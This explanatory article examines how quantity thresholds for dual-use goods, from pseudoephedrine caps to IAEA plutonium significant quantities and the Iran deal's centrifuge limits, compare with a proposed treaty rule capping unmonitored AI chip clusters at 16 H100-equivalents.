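# Quantity thresholds for dual-use goods as precedents for limits on AI chip concentration

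## What is a quantity threshold, and why has one been proposed for AI chips?

A quantity threshold is an amount at which a legal duty, an inspection goal or a ban begins to apply. Governments often set such thresholds for dual-use goods, which have both lawful and dangerous uses. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant, but illegal laboratories turn it into methamphetamine. Plutonium builds up in the fuel of power reactors, and a few kilograms of it can make a bomb. A total ban would affect many lawful users, so lawmakers apply the rule only at or above a set amount.

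Some researchers now propose the same treatment for AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. To stop anyone from secretly training a dangerously capable model, they would require every sizeable group of chips to be kept where inspectors can monitor it.

### Four forms of threshold

People call all of these rules "limits", but they work differently. A possession limit caps how much someone may hold at one time. A purchase cap restricts how much someone may buy over a period, such as a day or a month, regardless of how much they already have. A duty to report or declare allows the sale or holding but requires that an authority be told about it. An inspection goal sets the amount that inspectors must be able to notice if it goes missing.

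| Good | Rule | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the diversion of 8 kg | Inspection goal |
| Nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest precursors | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research | Possession limit |
| Common industrial chemicals with weapons uses | Under the same convention, states declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Duty to declare |
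| Cold medicine | US federal law lets a shopper buy at most 9 g of pseudoephedrine in 30 days | Cap on purchases |
| Cash | US banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day | Duty to report |
| Handguns | Virginia lets most buyers purchase one in 30 days | Cap on purchases |

Only one row in the table limits how much anyone may hold, and it applies to a state. This matters when someone cites these rules to support a cap on chips. A Virginian who buys a handgun every month can lawfully own a hundred within nine years. A business can keep a million dollars in its safe, and a bank has to report the cash only when the business deposits it. The chip proposal is stricter than either rule because it applies to chips that people already own.

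### FLOP, chips and clusters

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them through repeated calculation until the model performs well. Engineers measure the total calculation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, so even a slow machine can reach any given total of FLOP if it runs long enough.

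The usual reference for chip speed is the H100, an AI chip designed by the American company NVIDIA. It performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for training. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one H100, so a regulator can use it to add up the capacity of chips of different makes and generations. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task.

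The best worked-out chip limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that regulating capabilities directly would be preferable, but developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. They can estimate its FLOP, the number of operations used to train it, before they start. The paper acknowledges that FLOP is a rough proxy for capability. Good data and clever algorithms can make a model trained on fewer FLOP more capable than one trained on more, and researchers understand less well how extra computation after the main training run affects capabilities.

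A legal cap on FLOP would still rest on trust if nobody could check compliance. A central point of *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is that the ability to check may decide whether governments sign at all. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, contrasts hardware with software, which people can copy for almost nothing, alter instantly and send across any border. Chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and auditors can count them. The FLOP used in a training run equals the number of chips times their speed, the share of the time they spend working, and the length of the run. A regulator who limits the number of unmonitored chips therefore increases the time that a secret training run would need.

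### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, puts this reasoning into treaty language. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No government has adopted the text. The team sees no political will for it yet and calls its numbers best guesses that need further study.

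The draft sets rules for training runs according to their size. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand, give supervised access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without that ceiling, a developer could take one of the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and continue training it.

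These thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Both laws impose duties but don't prohibit the training. Aguirre also wants a hard cap but would initially set it at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI team's.

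The draft also sets what can be called a chip concentration limit, under which no one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners network them to share a workload. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers in a building reach the limit and a third exceeds it. In April 2026 the team began to count memory as well as speed, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the change as a way to make it harder to spread one training run over many small sites.

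A company could still own a million chips under this rule, provided they sit in facilities its government has declared and inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

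### Why 16 chips

The figure of 16 H100s follows from the FLOP thresholds. Using 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s can perform 16 × 2 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second. Real training keeps chips busy only part of the time. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic, and this reduces the rate to 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 625,000 seconds, or roughly 7 days, and 10^24 operations take a hundred times as long, about 2 years.

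The authors work out these times for clusters of many sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban begins) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

The owner of 16 undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold undetected in a week. The authors accept this because models of that size have so far looked harmless. Reaching the ban would take the same chips two years, which the authors assume is too long for an evader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. In that time 16 chips would get a little over a third of the way to the ban, and an evader would need about 43 chips to reach it. But the nine-month figure applies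 to companies in a fast-moving race. An evader whose rivals had all stopped would presumably lose less by waiting.

The post-training ceiling looks weaker on the same arithmetic. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, which is short enough to be practical. The cluster limit would therefore delay someone improving an existing open model by much less than the two-year figure suggests, and the draft has to rely on its other provisions, such as the ban on certain AI research.

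Cost and convenience also shaped the choice. In mid-2025 a set of 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which makes 16 of them equivalent to about 50 to 160 home computers. A person could not exceed the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles. The same document compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some academics would be close to the threshold.

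The draft does not set its limit below 16 chips mainly because small clusters are hard to find. A companion post on FLOP thresholds concedes that even a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A cut to 8 nevertheless remains an option, partly because algorithms are improving. By one cited estimate, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a limit of 16 would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 2 after two to give the same protection, and soon afterwards it would have to cover ordinary home computers. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as hardware. If governments could not enforce the research ban, a fixed chip limit probably would not last.

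A fixed threshold also covers smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster. A single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 server system already exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Aguirre acknowledges this drawback in his own plan, whose threshold might eventually cover single chips.

Others think 16 is already too low. When the team announced the draft, one commenter pointed out that the largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match. The commenter argued that because those runs had caused no catastrophe, the rule could safely allow more hardware. They proposed a limit at which an unmonitored cluster would need about 50 years to match the largest runs, allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and arrived at 64 chips.

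The team replied that the two sides mostly disagreed about the ceiling, which the commenter put at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the team at 10^24, and that 8-bit training would halve the commenter's time estimates. Sixty-four chips would reach the draft's limit in about six months. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model requires, so the team set its ceiling well below today's largest runs. It expects that the same amount of computation will probably produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect. The commenter's tenfold allowance would last only about two years at the threefold annual rate of improvement, unless the research ban slowed it.

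Still, the threshold of 16 chips depends heavily on the ceiling of 10^24. A ban at 10^26 with the same two-year delay would give a threshold of 1,600 chips, and inspectors would have a far better chance of finding a cluster of that size. The case for 16 is therefore only as strong as the case for the low ceiling, and that case rests on precaution.

### Five questions for comparing thresholds

The draft draws its precedents mainly from arms control, such as the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It uses them to show that states can carry out such a plan, not that the plan would work. Thresholds on goods in everyday trade offer evidence of whether it would work, because people have had years to look for ways around them. Five questions help compare any such rule with the chip proposal.

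1. What does the rule count? The draft counts computing capacity and memory, both in H100-equivalents. The make of the chip does not matter, nor does its price.
2. Whose holdings does the rule add together? For a networked cluster the draft looks at location and connection, where a purchase cap looks at the buyer. Two strangers who share a server room could jointly exceed 16.
3. Over what period? The chip limit applies at every moment, so there is no monthly allowance to use up. The FLOP thresholds apply to each training run, however long it lasts.
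4. Who keeps the count? Governments compile the registers and an international technical body coordinates the checks, while the United States and China also gather intelligence on their own account.
5. What happens below the line? Owners may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents wherever they like, on condition that they do not link them into something larger, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of the loose chips.

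## Where does the nuclear "significant quantity" come from, and what does it do?

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, but the term originally had no number attached. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The model agreement for these inspections aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons or unknown purposes. Its drafters did not define "timely" or "significant quantities".

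That job fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts the Agency set up in 1975. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the panel decided that inspectors needed four numbers: an amount, a time limit, a probability of catching a diversion, and an acceptable rate of false alarms. In 1977 it submitted estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the Agency accepted them on those terms. The Agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, gave the same uranium figures that inspectors use today.

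### The amounts and the time limits

The current edition of that glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount depends on the material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, and enrichment raises that share. Fuel for power reactors is typically enriched to about 4 percent. The Agency classes uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched and treats it, like plutonium, as direct-use material, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

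| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to convert it into weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
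| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The figures for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so 75 kg at 4 percent enrichment means 1,875 kg of uranium in total. The threshold for natural uranium is 10 tonnes in total, containing about 70 kg of uranium-235.

The amounts allow for material unavoidably lost as scrap or residue during processing, so the Agency warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common description of 8 kg as the amount in one bomb, and also to calling it the minimum needed for one. The Agency claims only that a weapon cannot be ruled out at about this amount.

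The conversion times assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has finished all the non-nuclear parts. To give warning before such a state has its nuclear components, inspectors must notice the missing material within that time. The one-month, three-month and one-year goals come from an earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes. They were the default, but the Agency could set longer ones for a state where it had concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities existed.

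### What a state may do with less than 8 kg

The 8 kg figure for plutonium is only an inspection goal and gives no state a right to hold or divert a smaller amount. A non-nuclear-weapon state with 7 kg of plutonium has the same basic obligations as one with 70 kg. Its safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the treaty forbids it to make a weapon from any amount.

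The inspection goal for each facility has two parts. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year. More frequent checks should also let them conclude that nobody removed that much abruptly. The Agency needs both because a state could take the whole amount at once or a few hundred grams at a time.

States can ask the Agency to exempt some material from safeguards, but they must bring it back under safeguards if they want to process or store it together with safeguarded material. Many states must also report the quantities, uses and locations of their exempt material.

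The chip proposal works differently, because its figure of 16 H100-equivalents is also the amount that owners may keep unmonitored. Nuclear diplomacy has produced caps on holdings too, such as the limits Iran accepted on its uranium stock and centrifuges in 2015, but negotiators did not derive those from the 8 kg rule.

### How inspectors balance the books

Inspectors look for missing material mainly through accounting. The plant's operator measures what was there at the start of the period, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is there at the end:

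material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg in fuel and ships out 7,900 kg, so by its books 600 kg should remain. The operator measures 560 kg. The material unaccounted for is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. IAEA inspectors independently check at least some of the operator's data to make sure nobody has falsified the records.

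In a plant of this size, a gap of 40 kg in the books proves very little, because residue and measurement error can produce the same gap as theft. Operators can count fuel assemblies one by one, but a separation plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, which they have to measure. Powder sticks to equipment and settles in cracks, and some of it may come out only when workers dismantle the plant. Scrap and waste are also hard to measure accurately.

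Whether 40 kg should worry anyone depends on the measurement error. Suppose the standard deviation of the error, which describes its typical size, is 1 percent of the 8,000 kg of plutonium handled, or 80 kg. Even if nobody took anything, the books would show a gap or surplus of more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

The Agency's expert panel recommended at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. To hold false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any gap smaller than about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. They would detect a diversion of exactly 132 kg only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the diversion must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg, or 33 significant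 quantities.

By the same calculation, the chance of detecting the loss of a single significant quantity is about 6 percent. Since the alarm would sound 5 percent of the time with nothing missing, one annual balance at this plant gives almost no information about a loss of 8 kg. The measurement error would have to be about thirty times smaller, or 0.03 percent, for the annual balance to meet the goal.

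Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, reach nearly the same result for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, putting the smallest reliably detectable loss at 246 kg. Used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, and a share slightly below that would explain the gap between the two results. Losses are easier to detect at smaller plants because the error shrinks with the amount handled. Cochran calculates that a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of fuel a year would have unexplained differences of half to one significant quantity annually.

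According to a US congressional report that Kuperman and colleagues cite, the Agency responded by adopting a looser accounting standard based on what instruments could then detect. They object that this made the goal fit the available safeguards. But a stricter alarm would not have solved the problem, because with the same instruments, inspectors can catch more diversions only by accepting more false alarms. Each false alarm interrupts work at the plant, and past experience suggests that operators who hear too many begin to ignore them or switch the system off.

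### Seals, cameras and more frequent balances

Accounting alone is not precise enough to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium at a large plant, so the Agency adds containment and surveillance. A seal on a tank of plutonium solution shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and cameras over a storage pool record the movement of used fuel. Neither depends on measuring plutonium to within a fraction of a percent. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field.

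Seals and cameras work well for material that sits still or moves in large pieces. Inside a separation plant, plutonium flows through a complex network of pipes, valves and pumps, much of which cameras cannot monitor. Kuperman and colleagues therefore consider these measures a useful supplement to accounting but not a replacement for it.

If the error stays at 1 percent of the plutonium handled, more frequent balances also have smaller errors in kilograms, because each one covers less plutonium. A balance covering about 240 kg, which the example plant handles every 11 days, would reliably reveal a loss of 8 kg. This calculation leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment, so the real interval would have to be shorter. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, concluded in 1990 that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity.

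A full inventory takes about a week because workers have to clean out the equipment and measure what they find. A plant that did one every week would have little time to operate. Near-real-time accountancy is meant to avoid the shutdown by using instruments to estimate the amount of material while the plant runs. Its value depends on how accurate those estimates are.

Frequent balances are also less effective against a slow diversion. Someone could take 8 kg over a year by removing about 240 g in each of 33 accounting periods, and no single balance would reveal it. Inspectors can add the balances together, which partly cancels random errors. In the best case they could then reliably detect a total loss of about 46 kg over the year, which is much better than 264 kg but still nearly six significant quantities. If an instrument always reads slightly high or low, its errors do not cancel and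 most of the improvement disappears.

All of these methods require access. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the Agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities, which the EU blames on Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

### From the single plant to the whole state

Accounting at declared plants cannot find undeclared ones. In the early 1990s the Agency discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By 30 June 2025, 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought the protocol into force.

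The Agency also changed how it uses the significant quantity. Its older criteria set goals for each facility, which left room for a state to take a little from several plants, or to borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection. Inspectors now map the routes by which the state as a whole could acquire one significant quantity, including steps at secret sites. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how they estimate the time each route would take. They check more often and more intensively on routes that are short, especially those of two years or less, or that involve sensitive material.

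The Agency may reduce inspections at a state's declared plants once it has concluded that the state has no undeclared activities. Kuperman and colleagues consider this risky. They argue that it is safe only if the Agency could find every secret facility and nobody could ship diverted material to another country for processing, and they doubt both. They welcome the less predictable inspections and the search for hidden plants, but want these in addition to strict accounting.

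### Are the figures too high?

In an earlier report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran, a physicist there, and his colleague Christopher Paine argued that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were not technically defensible and that the Agency should cut them by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number, a difference Moore attributes to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

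The line at 20 percent enrichment can also be criticized. Just below it, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors have a year to notice a loss. At 20 percent, the quantity falls to 25 kg and the time to a month. Cochran calculates that one significant quantity of uranium from just below the line would yield three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium after further enrichment. The one-year allowance therefore depends on how quickly a state could finish the enrichment.

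Cochran also criticises the time limits. The Agency estimates that a state could convert metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, which he finds reasonable, but its detection goal is a month. The state could therefore finish the components before inspectors were due to notice the loss. He adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a determined state, and that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

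Defenders of the present figures can argue that the expert panel offered them as planning guidelines and that they allow for losses a state would suffer in practice. Moore does not claim that the figures are technically right, but he explains why changing them is difficult. Halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the Agency is already short of money, so any change would become a political dispute among the governments that fund the Agency. He concludes that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon without detection, the system has a gap that governments should recognise and keep reassessing.

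These arguments explain why the Agency keeps the figures, but they do not answer Cochran and Paine's technical objection. The glossary defines a significant quantity as the amount of material at which a weapon cannot be ruled out, so an agency that planned for a more capable adversary would have to choose a lower number. At the largest plants, a lower number would change little by itself. Lowering the figure to 4 kg would increase the blind spot at the example plant from 33 significant quantities to 66, but the annual balance would still miss the same losses in kilograms. The choice matters more where the Agency can count whole items and the figure determines how often inspectors visit.

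### States with very little material

Most countries have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, and routine inspections there would waste the Agency's time. In 1974 it standardised the small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the usual procedures for these states. The protocol is closer than the 8 kg rule to a threshold below which duties no longer apply, although the state's promise not to make weapons still applies in full.

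The original text also suspended the Agency's means of checking whether a state was below the threshold. A state did not have to give the Agency an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the Agency could not exercise its right to verify what the state held, so inspectors had to rely on the state's own statement that it had little nuclear material.

In 2005 the Agency's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. States that adopt it must submit the initial report, and inspectors regain the right to visit. A state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one cannot adopt the revised protocol.

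Saudi Arabia's case shows why the last condition matters. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) records that in November 2023 the country's first research reactor was almost complete while the original protocol was still in force. In September the government had announced that it would give up the protocol, and the IAEA confirms that it did so in 2024. If it had kept the protocol, the IAEA would have had far weaker rights in a country with a new reactor.

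The revision applied only to states that agreed to change their own protocols. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the original version. By 30 June 2025, 13 did, while 86 had the revised text. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for states with the original version, not even that their declared material remains in peaceful use. In June 2026, more than twenty years after the Board's decision, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.

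## Has a limit on the number of connected machines been tried before?

The closest precedent is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran agreed in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It capped the number of uranium centrifuges Iran could run, in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA's significant quantities, by contrast, only guide inspections.

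A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest, but one machine raises the share of uranium-235 only a little. Operators therefore pipe many machines together into cascades, where each stage enriches the output of the one before.

### The caps

The main limits appear in the agreement's technical annex, the EEAS's *Annex I* (the EEAS is the European Union's diplomatic service):

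| What the agreement limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium, all at the Natanz plant | 5,060 of Iran's oldest type, the IR-1, in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at the underground Fordow plant, none enriching uranium | 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |

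Operators feed uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges as a gas, and 300 kg of it contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Before the agreement, Iran had about 10,000 kg of low enriched uranium and about 19,000 installed centrifuges.

Iran was allowed to keep its surplus machines, which it moved to a hall at Natanz that the IAEA monitored continuously. It could take one out only to replace a failed machine of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Iran therefore owned about 13,000 centrifuges that it could not run, much as a company under the draft AI agreement could own any number of chips in monitored facilities.

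The agreement also covered the connections between machines. Iran had to dismantle the surplus cascades' pipes, valves and pressure sensors, along with the electrical units that control the machines' speed, and put them in the same storage. Anyone who wanted to use the surplus machines would have had to rebuild these connections as well as move the machines. Iran also had to leave the 30 working cascades in their existing arrangement, which matters because the piping affects how efficiently a cascade can reach high enrichment. Four cascades stayed in place at Fordow, but without the pipes that would let one feed another. At a pilot plant, Iran disabled a cascade by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipework.

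The cap on uranium needed an aggregation rule, which says which holdings count towards the total. Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors did not count. Fuel made in Iran was exempt only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran got below 300 kg by sending much of its surplus abroad in exchange for natural uranium, and the other parties let it leave enriched material in nuclear waste and laboratory contamination out of the total. Iran could hold unlimited natural uranium.

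### From one year to 5,060 machines

The negotiators based the limits on how long Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which sets out the April 2015 framework, calls this the "breakout timeline". American officials estimated it at two to three months, and the limits were meant to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

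A simplified calculation shows how a number of machines follows from that target. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, it takes roughly 5,000 units to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material containing 25 kg of uranium-235, one significant quantity. An IR-1 does about one unit a year, the rating that the commission overseeing the agreement gave it in a decision of January 2016, which the EEAS (2016) published. So:

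time = work needed ÷ (machines × work per machine per year) = 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 1) ≈ 1 year

A cap on machines alone would not have achieved this, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 3.67 percent. If Iran had kept its large stock, it would have needed only about 1,500 more units of enrichment work, which 5,060 machines could do in three to four months. The capped stock contained only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, and using it first would have saved Iran less than two months. These estimates exclude the time to rearrange the cascades.

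The calculation also depends on the type of machine, since newer centrifuges do more work. The agreement therefore allowed only IR-1s to produce enriched uranium and restricted newer models to small tests. For some of these tests, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes so that nobody could draw off the enriched uranium. The cap on machines would have expired in January 2026 even if every party had kept its promises. For the three years after that, the commission had planned to compare newer centrifuges with the IR-1 by measuring their output in working cascades.

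Scher and colleagues derive their limit of 16 chips from a training ceiling by the same division, with FLOP in place of separative work and the H100-equivalent as the common unit. Like the negotiators, they need a second limit to account for work already done, so they set a lower ceiling on further training of existing models. Their starting figure is much less certain, because nobody knows how many FLOP make a model dangerous, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires. Inspectors watched Iran's centrifuges closely, so the one-year delay was meant to give governments time to respond to a breach. Nobody would be monitoring the owner of 16 chips, so the two-year delay has to be long enough to make the attempt pointless.

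### How inspectors kept count

The IAEA could visit the Natanz enrichment plants daily. Online instruments measured the enrichment level, and electronic seals transmitted their status to on-site inspectors. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors.

These measures covered only the declared plants, so inspectors also tracked centrifuge parts in case Iran built machines for a secret one. Every centrifuge needs a rotor tube, the cylinder that spins, and some designs join sections of the rotor with flexible pieces called bellows. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing machines, and inspectors could number and count them. Inspectors also monitored the equipment that makes these parts. This arrangement was to last 20 years, twice as long as the cap on the machines.

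If the IAEA suspected undeclared activity somewhere else, it could ask for access, which Iran could delay for up to 24 days. The two sides had 14 days to agree on arrangements. The commission then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or at least five votes out of eight, and Iran had 3 days to comply.

The IAEA reported the results every quarter. In February 2018, its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* confirmed that Natanz had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed in 30 cascades. Iran had taken 20 machines out of storage to replace failed ones. The next report, in May, put the uranium stock at 123.9 kg, against a limit of 202.8 kg. At Fordow, inspectors found 1,020 machines in six cascades, five in a small test layout, one on its own and 18 in storage, for a total of 1,044.

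Such precision was possible because centrifuges are separate objects that people can number, unlike the plutonium solutions and powders that are hard to account for at a large separation plant. The whole operation, including wider inspections under the Additional Protocol, cost about €9.2 million a year.

The count of parts started from an inventory that Iran supplied, so monitoring of later production would not have revealed any rotors Iran had hidden beforehand. In May 2018 the IAEA was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear material or activities. The evidence that Iran kept to the caps is therefore much stronger for its declared plants than for the country as a whole.

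### The bargain fails first

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018, even though inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. The next day, Amano (2018) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. The United States also reimposed sanctions on Iran's oil exports and financial transactions.

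Iran stayed below the uranium cap for another year, then announced on 8 May 2019 that it would no longer respect the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, Iran wanted to press the remaining parties to help it get around the sanctions, especially to sell its oil.

On 1 July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had a stock of 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg above the limit (IAEA, 2019). This included 6.2 kg in scrap and 4.3 kg in fuel assemblies and rods, so the breach depended on which material the parties had agreed to count. A week later, online instruments showed that Iran was enriching uranium above 3.67 percent (IAEA, 2019).

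Inspectors measured a breach of about one percent, but this was an easy test of detection because Iran had announced its intentions in advance. It shows that they could accurately measure what Iran let them see, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have caught a state that was trying to hide a breach.

Inspectors kept measuring Iran's uranium stock after the cap had lost all practical effect. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* reports that the stock reached 1,571 kg in June 2020, nearly eight times the limit, and that Iran had not curtailed inspections. For almost two years, governments had reliable figures on a growing violation but could not agree on how to stop it.

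### The count fails next

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether, including the Additional Protocol. It no longer let the IAEA monitor the production of centrifuge parts. Monitoring equipment stayed in place for a time, but inspectors had to service it at least every three months, and Iran did not always let them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* says that in June 2021 Iran removed four cameras from a workshop that made centrifuge components. A year later it removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the agreement.

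The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where things are and who has had access to them. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will not be able to restore this record for centrifuges, rotors and bellows. Inspectors can return to a plant and count the machines there, but they cannot work out how many might be somewhere else unless they know how many rotors Iran made while nobody was watching.

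Ordinary safeguards continued at the declared plants, so the IAEA could still count the installed machines and measure the uranium. Just before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the three plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades. That was about as many centrifuges as before the agreement, and some were more advanced types. Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten significant quantities.

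The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety when the attacks, which the United States later joined, began on 13 June. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. This also interrupted the count of uranium. The inspectors' instruments and methods had worked while they had access, but that access depended on Iran's consent. Iran had accepted the extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, so when that exchange broke down, the monitoring was at risk as well as the caps. The attacks then disrupted even the basic inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required independently of the 2015 agreement.

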